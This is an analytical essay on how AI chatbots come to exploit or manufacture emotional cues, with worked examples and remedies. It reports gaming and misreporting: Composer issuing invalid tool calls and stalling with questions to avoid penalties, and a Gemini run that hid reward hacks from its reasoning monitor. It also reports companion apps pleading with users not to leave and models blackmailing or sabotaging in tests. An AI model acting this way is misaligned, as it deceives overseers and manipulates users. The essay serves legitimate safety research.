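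Someone who wanted to exploit this would do best to write a full biography. Adding an age to the phrase "a person in need" raised the average donation by 38 cents. Adding gender, name and home town then lowered it, and only a full biography brought it back up to $3.62. However, a biography that works on Kimi K2.5 might raise less from GPT-5.2.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that language models rated people's moral character more highly when those people had suffered a minor wrong. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, about the same as in humans, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second scenario, two of the four models tested showed no increase. A model that rates people more highly when they say they have been wronged might also be more likely to believe their later claims, but these ratings don't test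 that.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns that represent broad emotion concepts, such as fear or calm. When they artificially strengthened the patterns for positive emotions while Claude was writing, it became more sycophantic.

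This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation because the researchers changed the pattern themselves. It doesn't establish that Claude feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, suggests that such mechanisms may arise naturally because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits.

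The result suggests that the warm models may have agreed with sad users because sad messages activated patterns linked to affection or tenderness, which made agreement more likely. To test this, researchers could measure these patterns in a warm model as it reads a sad message, then suppress them and see whether the extra errors disappear.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models that never gave in to a patient in SycoEval-EM. The two findings are compatible because strengthening a pattern by hand can push it further than any ordinary message does. Strengthening an emotion pattern can therefore make a model sycophantic even if the model never gave in during 75 conversations with a pushy patient.

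### Testing with real need

In SycoEval-EM, no patient needed what they asked for. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would send home a patient with a brain haemorrhage. MedPRESS includes patients who resist care, but it also counts agreement under pressure as the error, so a model that always contradicted the patient would do well.

Raiyan's basic experiment has the opposite flaw, because a model can pass it by helping everyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no bias because it gave every cause five dollars, the maximum, so it didn't distinguish between them. Signalling theory predicts that when displaying need requires no sacrifice, either everyone or no one gets help, and each of these tests lets a model pass with one of those outcomes.

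A better test would vary need and distress separately. The headache study could add patients whose symptoms do call for a scan, such as a sudden headache worse than any before, and make half of each group calm and half distressed. The invented figures below show how often three models might order a scan.

| The model's approach | Calm, no need | Distressed, no need | Calm, in need | Distressed, in need |
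|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goes by the symptoms | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Goes by the distress | 5% | 50% | 50% | 95% |

A test limited to distressed patients who don't need a scan would give the top rank to the model that refuses everyone. The full table shows that this model fails every patient who needs one. It also shows that the model that relies on distress misses half of the patients who need a scan but describe their symptoms calmly. That model would neglect such patients even if nobody exaggerated.

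The warmth study doesn't need these extra cases, because facts such as the Earth's shape don't depend on the user's mood. A medical test can also do without them if its script includes the symptoms. Tests are harder to design for pleas where the distress is most of the evidence, as with the passenger who says his father is dying. Since the true and false versions of his message may be identical, a useful test would have to specify how many such messages are true and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It would also have to let the model ask a question or check a record before deciding, as a sensible clerk would.

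## What deployed products and trials with users show

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the reward or wrote the user's lines. Commercial products have users with real troubles, but companies usually change several things at once and disclose only part of what they did. Showing manufacture in a product requires evidence that the AI caused the cues and that it did so because training had rewarded it for them. Without evidence about training, the behaviour might equally come from the company's instructions or users' requests. Such a case can still show that a cue is poor because it rises without any gain in wellbeing.

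### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

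OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

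An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he will resign tomorrow to become a day trader. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 60 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. A small change in the weights can therefore favour the flattering reply, even though nobody chose to reward flattery and every thumbs-up was sincere.

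OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The results of its standard tests of abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one by giving the new one to a small number of users. Those users liked the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

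The A/B test was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same signal the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

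This is the most prominent case of probable manufacture in a product. OpenAI added users' approval to the reward, and the model began to seek users' approval in ways that were bad for them, as Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Restoring the old model reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible.

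### A coding model that avoided bad marks

Cursor, which makes programming software, reported a clearer case in 2026. It trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to the model's work, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model learned to avoid penalties.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

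In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit the customer keeps earns 1 point, an edit she rejects loses 1, and a question earns nothing. If Composer has a 40 per cent chance of getting the edit right, editing earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores higher, however clear her request was. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward, which stabilised its behaviour.

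The customers' responses serve as a cue of satisfaction, much like a smile or a rating, although no emotion is involved. Composer reduced the number of bad responses without doing better work, as a chatbot would if it changed the subject whenever a user mentioned her divorce. Composer prevented unwelcome cues rather than producing welcome ones, but the incentive is the same. The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is better than in OpenAI's case, because Cursor identified the specific flaws in its reward and corrected them.

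Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users, since people who are trying to get something done notice when it doesn't happen. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and usually respond within an hour, but a user who receives bad advice about her marriage may not find out for years.

In an A/B test by Cursor, an improved version of Composer produced 2.28 per cent more edits that stayed in customers' code and 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both figures could improve if a model attempted only easy edits, so they mean little unless Cursor also tracks how often the model makes edits.

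### Social reward hacking

Some systems raise their reward by acting on the user's feelings about them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call this "social reward hacking". They define it as an AI using social and relational signals to shape what a user wants and perceives, putting short-term rewards ahead of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

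Flattery is one example, and emotional appeals to stop a user from ending the relationship are another. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that Replika, a companion app, directly dissuaded users from deleting it. They connect this to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to correct an AI or shut it down without resistance. A chatbot that makes its user feel too guilty to leave has resisted shutdown, even if it has no technical means of preventing it.

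Kirk and colleagues apply the idea to behaviour that emerges from training, but add that the same behaviour is consistent with companies deliberately designing a product to exploit its users. Which explanation is right affects who is to blame and how to fix the problem. If a company instructs its chatbot to plead with users who try to leave, the chatbot is working as designed, so this isn't reward hacking in the ordinary sense, and changing the reward would not remove the instruction.

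### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

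Across five of the six chatbot apps studied, 37.4 per cent of the replies to users saying goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss.

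The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, then said goodbye and received a reply the researchers chose. In another, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges with a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average number of messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
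|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while some of the other replies annoyed them into answering back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and that it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

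These experiments are good evidence that time spent and messages sent are poor signs of whether people like a conversation, let alone benefit from it. A company that rewarded its chatbot for either would reinforce the hint most strongly. Customers' anger would do little to correct this, because the hint made people no more likely to say they would leave the app.

But the study doesn't show that training produced the manipulative replies on the real apps, so they may be a case of manufacture or, just as possibly, of ordinary design. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from optimisation, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of other training. Character.ai also offers characters that its users create, so a girlfriend character may be possessive because a user wrote her that way. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion app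 can do without them, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to isolate the reason.

### Harmful conversations that users rated highly

Anthropic has looked for related problems in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher saw the text. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values.

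Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent unchanged and later regretted.

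The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when the user had apparently acted against their own values.

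The last two results fit the explanation that people rate conversations badly when they have noticed the harm. Someone who still believes that her neighbours are spying on her has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed with her. However, the researchers identified actions against a user's values partly by looking for expressions of regret, so those conversations were almost certain to get low ratings.

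Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, the kind of reward model used to train chatbots, would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited it, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best reply from larger and larger sets. Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common among those selected as the sets grew. The preference model therefore neither favoured such replies, as users seemed to, nor discouraged them.

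This study therefore shows that the cue is poor, but it provides little evidence that the cue was manufactured. Users contributed a great deal themselves, often asking for validation with questions such as "am I wrong?" and building on the answers. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during 2025, most clearly from about June, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

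### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Randomised trials can show whether a behaviour that people like also does them good, which product data cannot. The chatbots in the trials below did not learn from participants' reactions, so the results can show that a cue is a poor sign of benefit, but not that a system learned to manufacture the cue.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten finished. The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had found a pattern of internal activity, v, that made the model seek a relationship by joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user. During each conversation they added λv to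 the model's activity, where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model became warmer when λ was positive, and colder and more formal when it was negative.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one value of λ, emotional or political topics, and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking AI (λ above zero) with those given a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero).

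| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference (+0.2 points) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
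| Emotional health after four weeks | None (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

The emotional health measure combined established questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, while the social health measure mainly covered loneliness and contact with others. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the null result rules out all but a tiny average difference between the two kinds of AI over four weeks. It does not rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people or over several years.

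If a developer had rewarded the AIs for improving users' mood during each of the 20 daily sessions, the relationship-seeking AI would have received about 50 points more per user than the other one, without any lasting gain in emotional health. People also rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging in the first session, but its lead had shrunk to 4 by the twentieth. A company that collects ratings after single conversations, as is usual in training, would therefore overestimate how much people will like such an AI a month later.

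Attachment, measured by sadness at the end of each week's conversations, grew over the month even as people felt less understood. It grew more steeply with the relationship-seeking AI. Much of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that the study was over. The researchers compared each person's trends in liking and sadness, and found that 23 per cent were becoming more attached to the AI while liking it less. They estimate that a relationship-seeking AI puts one additional person in this group for every 23 who use it.

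More warmth attracted users only up to a point. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28, so a developer who adjusted warmth based on users' reactions would probably increase it further. However, the same adjustment also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

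Conversation topic mattered more than the AI's personality for some outcomes. Talking about emotional subjects raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for a relationship-seeking personality. After a month, people who had discussed emotional subjects also had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a rough baseline of 1,506 people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group had improved a little, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit more than harm. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. In ordinary use people choose their own topics, so a product's effects will depend heavily on what its users talk about.

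### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that interferes with daily life.

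On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both coefficients were −0.02, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot or the season caused these changes.

Longer daily use was associated with worse results on all four measures: more loneliness, less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the association may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The analysis adjusted for age, gender and initial loneliness, but not for a bereavement or break-up during the month. People who had used companion chatbots before the study also ended up more dependent.

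People who used the engaging voice spent the most time with the chatbot, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, they were less dependent on it and slightly less lonely than people who used text. The adjustment makes this result harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot. Among heavy users, the advantages of voice over text shrank or disappeared, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

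Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than freely chosen topics, but with less dependence and less problematic use. A company that measured only minutes of use would miss these differences, and could not tell whether people stayed because they liked the voice or because they had nobody else to talk to. Time spent is therefore a poor cue, but the trial does not support the view that designs that keep people longer always make them more dependent.

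### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether people prefer an AI that serves them badly, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models told them otherwise in 51 per cent of cases, on average.

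They then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

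| Effect of an AI that took the user's side | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right (1–7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Adjusting for personality, age and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and finds that even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

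The quality ratings are the most important result for care-based objectives. If a developer had asked these participants which AI was better and trained on their answers, the training would have favoured the one that made them less willing to apologise. The researchers set the AI's attitude by instruction, so the participants' preference did not result from a model being trained to win their approval.

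The size of the effects is harder to interpret. The live experiment used an AI instructed to find the person's behaviour unjustified as the comparison, not a neutral adviser. Some of the difference may therefore come from people yielding to criticism, and they may have rated this AI lower partly because it condemned them whatever they had done. The experiment also did not establish who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so people who became more certain they were right may have been right. The experiments measured what people intended to do immediately afterwards, but did not track whether they later apologised or whether their friendships suffered.

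The participants' written comments suggest that asking users whether the advice was fair, instead of whether they liked it, would not help much. People who had talked to the flattering AI described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as people who had talked to the critical one.

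## Which remedies have been tried and how well they work

### Asking again after the outcome

People rated flattering advice about a quarrel highly before they could have lost a friend by following it. One remedy is to collect the rating later, after the advice has had its effects. But waiting months for every rating would make training very slow, and letting people come to harm so that they can report on it would be wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the effects in *RLHS*.

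In the main test, a shop's chatbot can see the features of three products, such as televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. Another language model plays the customer, who needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and decides what to buy after the chat. The same model also acts as a "world model" by simulating whether the purchase meets that need. The simulated customer chooses the better of two conversations only after this simulation.

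Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying 800 euros when a suitable television cost 600 scores 0.75.

Training on ratings that the customer gave straight after the chat raised her satisfaction but made the real benefit negative, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on ratings she gave after the simulated outcome raised both. In a later test, 200 people shopped with one of the two chatbots, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement.

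| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings at the end of the chat, so a company comparing them by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

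The method can tolerate some mistakes in the simulation. As long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input, a chatbot's false claim about a television's resolution cannot improve the simulated television. But while the buyer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution, a woman who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice may never learn how the marriage would have gone. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false still received more approval than average.

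The study with people has a related gap. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings would not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained learned to do something very similar.

Training on hindsight feedback also made the model slightly less sycophantic on a general test outside shopping, lowering its score from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better). Training on immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700. Hindsight feedback does nothing against hijacking, because a man who lied about a dying father to get a fee waived will be just as pleased with the waiver a month later.

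### Giving no credit for changes to the user's mind

Later feedback still rewards the chatbot for changing how the user feels. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

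The designer picks a default action, such as a plain reply, and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. Training then scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed in that default way. If a is the action, ā the default and Z(a) the delicate state that follows a, ordinary training maximises

U(a, Z(a))

and a path-specific objective maximises

U(a, Z(ā))

An action can't raise the second score by changing Z.

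Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path but only 1 point by a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary learner pushes him into the river and earns 10. If the designer treats his position as delicate, training scores the short path as though he were still standing on it, so the robot takes the long path and earns 1. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, but the same objective would give a care-based robot no reason to pull him out.

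Farquhar and colleagues' second test used simulated recommendation systems that earned a point for every click. The simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating readers' tastes as delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The tastes still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random, so the method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it seems hard to prove. A lonely user's attachment to a chatbot that answers at any hour is probably not stable in this sense.

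Choosing what to treat as delicate is awkward for a mood reward. If the designer chooses the user's mood, the chatbot gets no credit for messages that change the cue by changing her mood, but it still gets credit for messages that change the cue directly. It would then earn reward only for making her report a better mood than she has.

A designer could treat a user's attachment to a chatbot as delicate, meaning that the chatbot gets no reward for improving her mood through attachment. Suppose that over a month practical help raises her mood by 10 points and growing attachment raises it by another 15. The chatbot would be rewarded only for the 10. To calculate this, the designer has to know how she would have felt without the attachment, and experiments cannot establish such effects over more than one step without further assumptions. Even a perfect calculation would address only signals that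 the AI itself manufactures. It would not help against a fraudster's story, which arrives before the AI acts.

### Protecting the process that sets the reward

Flattery can also change what raters approve of, and so change the reward function that developers train on the raters' choices. Everitt and colleagues propose several designs to prevent this kind of tampering. In the simplest, the AI judges future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains no reward by rewriting that function. Hibbard's plan to score futures by people's present values rests on the same principle.

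In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the function wrongly rewards rocks until the user corrects it, whether this design works depends on how the agent plans. If the agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though no correction could affect its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended. A companion app that accounted for corrections in its planning might steer people away from the complaints form.

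Another design uses the reward function that people would have supplied if the AI had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. For a chatbot, the developer would predict what raters would approve of after a month with a plain assistant, and train the chatbot on that prediction. The chatbot could then no longer increase its reward by winning raters over. But the prediction requires a good model of how people form their opinions, and the chatbot may ignore a sound correction that people would make only after using it.

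A design called direct learning is also relevant to hijacking. The AI treats what people want as unknown and uses their messages as evidence about it. In the grid, an agent that knows a source is untrustworthy does not learn from it. An airline's chatbot built this way could give little weight to the four-hundredth copy of the same story about a dying father.

This remedy is difficult to apply because the designer has to specify how likely true and false pleas are to look like the one the AI has received. The AI can't learn this from its own data, because it never observes what it is trying to infer. If the designer gets the figures wrong, the AI may dismiss genuine corrections and, by the same reasoning, genuine distress. The AI also has an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to get it.

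These designs are supported only by proofs and a toy grid, and the proofs need assumptions that a chatbot's users may not satisfy. One assumption is that the reward function affects only the reward. This may fail when a user's tastes change, because she will treat her friends differently as well as rate the chatbot differently. The designs also do not address ordinary reward hacking, such as giving an undeserved compliment to earn a high mood score.

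### Rewarding people's ability to act

An assistant could ignore mood and try to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much her actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations she could reach within a given number of steps. Someone who can reach eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and unlocking a door to eight more gives her 4 bits. The assistant can calculate this without knowing which room she prefers.

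In theory, this remedy deals with both hijacking and manufacture, because neither a fake sob nor a smile the AI has provoked earns it any reward. It is also closer to Gopnik's account of care than a mood score is, since in her account the aim is to raise a person who can decide for herself.

This remedy can harm people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes tests in a grid where an assistant helps a user while a bystander shares the space. The table shows the share of cases in which the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

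| What the assistant pursued | Assistant with a body | Assistant without a body |
|---|---|---|
| The user's empowerment | 56% | 31% |
| The user's goal, as inferred from her behaviour | 61% | 58% |

An assistant with a body could push only the boxes next to it. When an assistant pursuing empowerment could also intervene directly, for example by freezing the bystander in place, it harmed him in 27 per cent of cases. Goal inference did more harm to the bystander. The empowerment assistant had no incentive to stop him, because its calculation already assumed that he would move at random. An AI that finds one patient an earlier appointment may likewise take it from another.

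Counting options also treats deleting a betting app as a loss, because it reduces what a gambler can do, even though it may help her. Another weakness is that, outside a grid world, the assistant has to learn what people can do, largely from what they tell it. This makes hijacking possible again, since someone who wants access to another person's account can claim to be its owner and to have lost the password.

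### Training in character and principles

Developers can also try to teach an AI how a considerate person would reason, without rewarding it for anyone's reactions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied this approach to a different problem. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal.

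Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked as well as far larger sets of those examples and did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when Claude had not rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

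In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the stories show an AI setting healthy boundaries and staying composed in difficult conversations. A chatbot needs those skills when a patient keeps begging for a scan, but the experiments did not test whether the model had acquired them.

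Character training avoids one cause of manufacture if it replaces a reward for cues. Its benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward when training encourages it. A model that is taught good character and then trained on users' thumbs-up ratings may still learn to flatter them. The kind of character matters for preventing hijacking, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them more likely to agree with sad users' mistakes.

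Writing for another Anthropic team in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on tempting scenarios failed to improve separate audits. They reached their better methods after trying many variants.

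Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more success with failures that researchers can already measure. They had AI agents devise training fixes for ten such failures, including sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

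A fix that improves scores on standard sycophancy tests is encouraging for chatbots that flatter everybody, but it may not change the behaviour of one that singles out a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a model that singled out a few people, and its scores on those tests did not change.

### Penalising what shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may want to penalise a chatbot for writing that a compliment will get it a better rating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about this. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

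According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126 for example, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

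In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run did not involve emotions, but a care-based system gives developers many visible signs to penalise. Suppose a companion app is penalised whenever a user says she depends on it. It could avoid the penalty by making her less dependent, or by changing the subject whenever she brings it up. The booking assistant made a similar switch once a filter caught its lies.

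Developers can read a model's reasoning for warning signs without using that reasoning to compute the reward. But the reasoning may reveal less than it used to, even when training doesn't penalize what it contains. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

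### Checking displays

People adapt to penalties too. If an airline rejects every message that mentions a dying father, fraudsters will mention a dying mother instead. Checks that rely on something the sender can't rewrite are harder to evade.

Suppose 1,000 passengers plead for a waiver because a relative is ill, and 200 of them are telling the truth. The airline runs two checks, for example whether the new flight goes to the town where the relative is ill and whether someone at the hospital can confirm the story. In this invented example, each check passes 80 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, and their errors are independent.

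| The airline's rule | True claims granted | True claims refused | False claims granted | Share of granted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | 200 | 0 | 800 | 20% |
| Pass either check | 192 | 8 | 152 | 56% |
| Pass the first check | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| Pass both checks | 128 | 72 | 8 | 94% |

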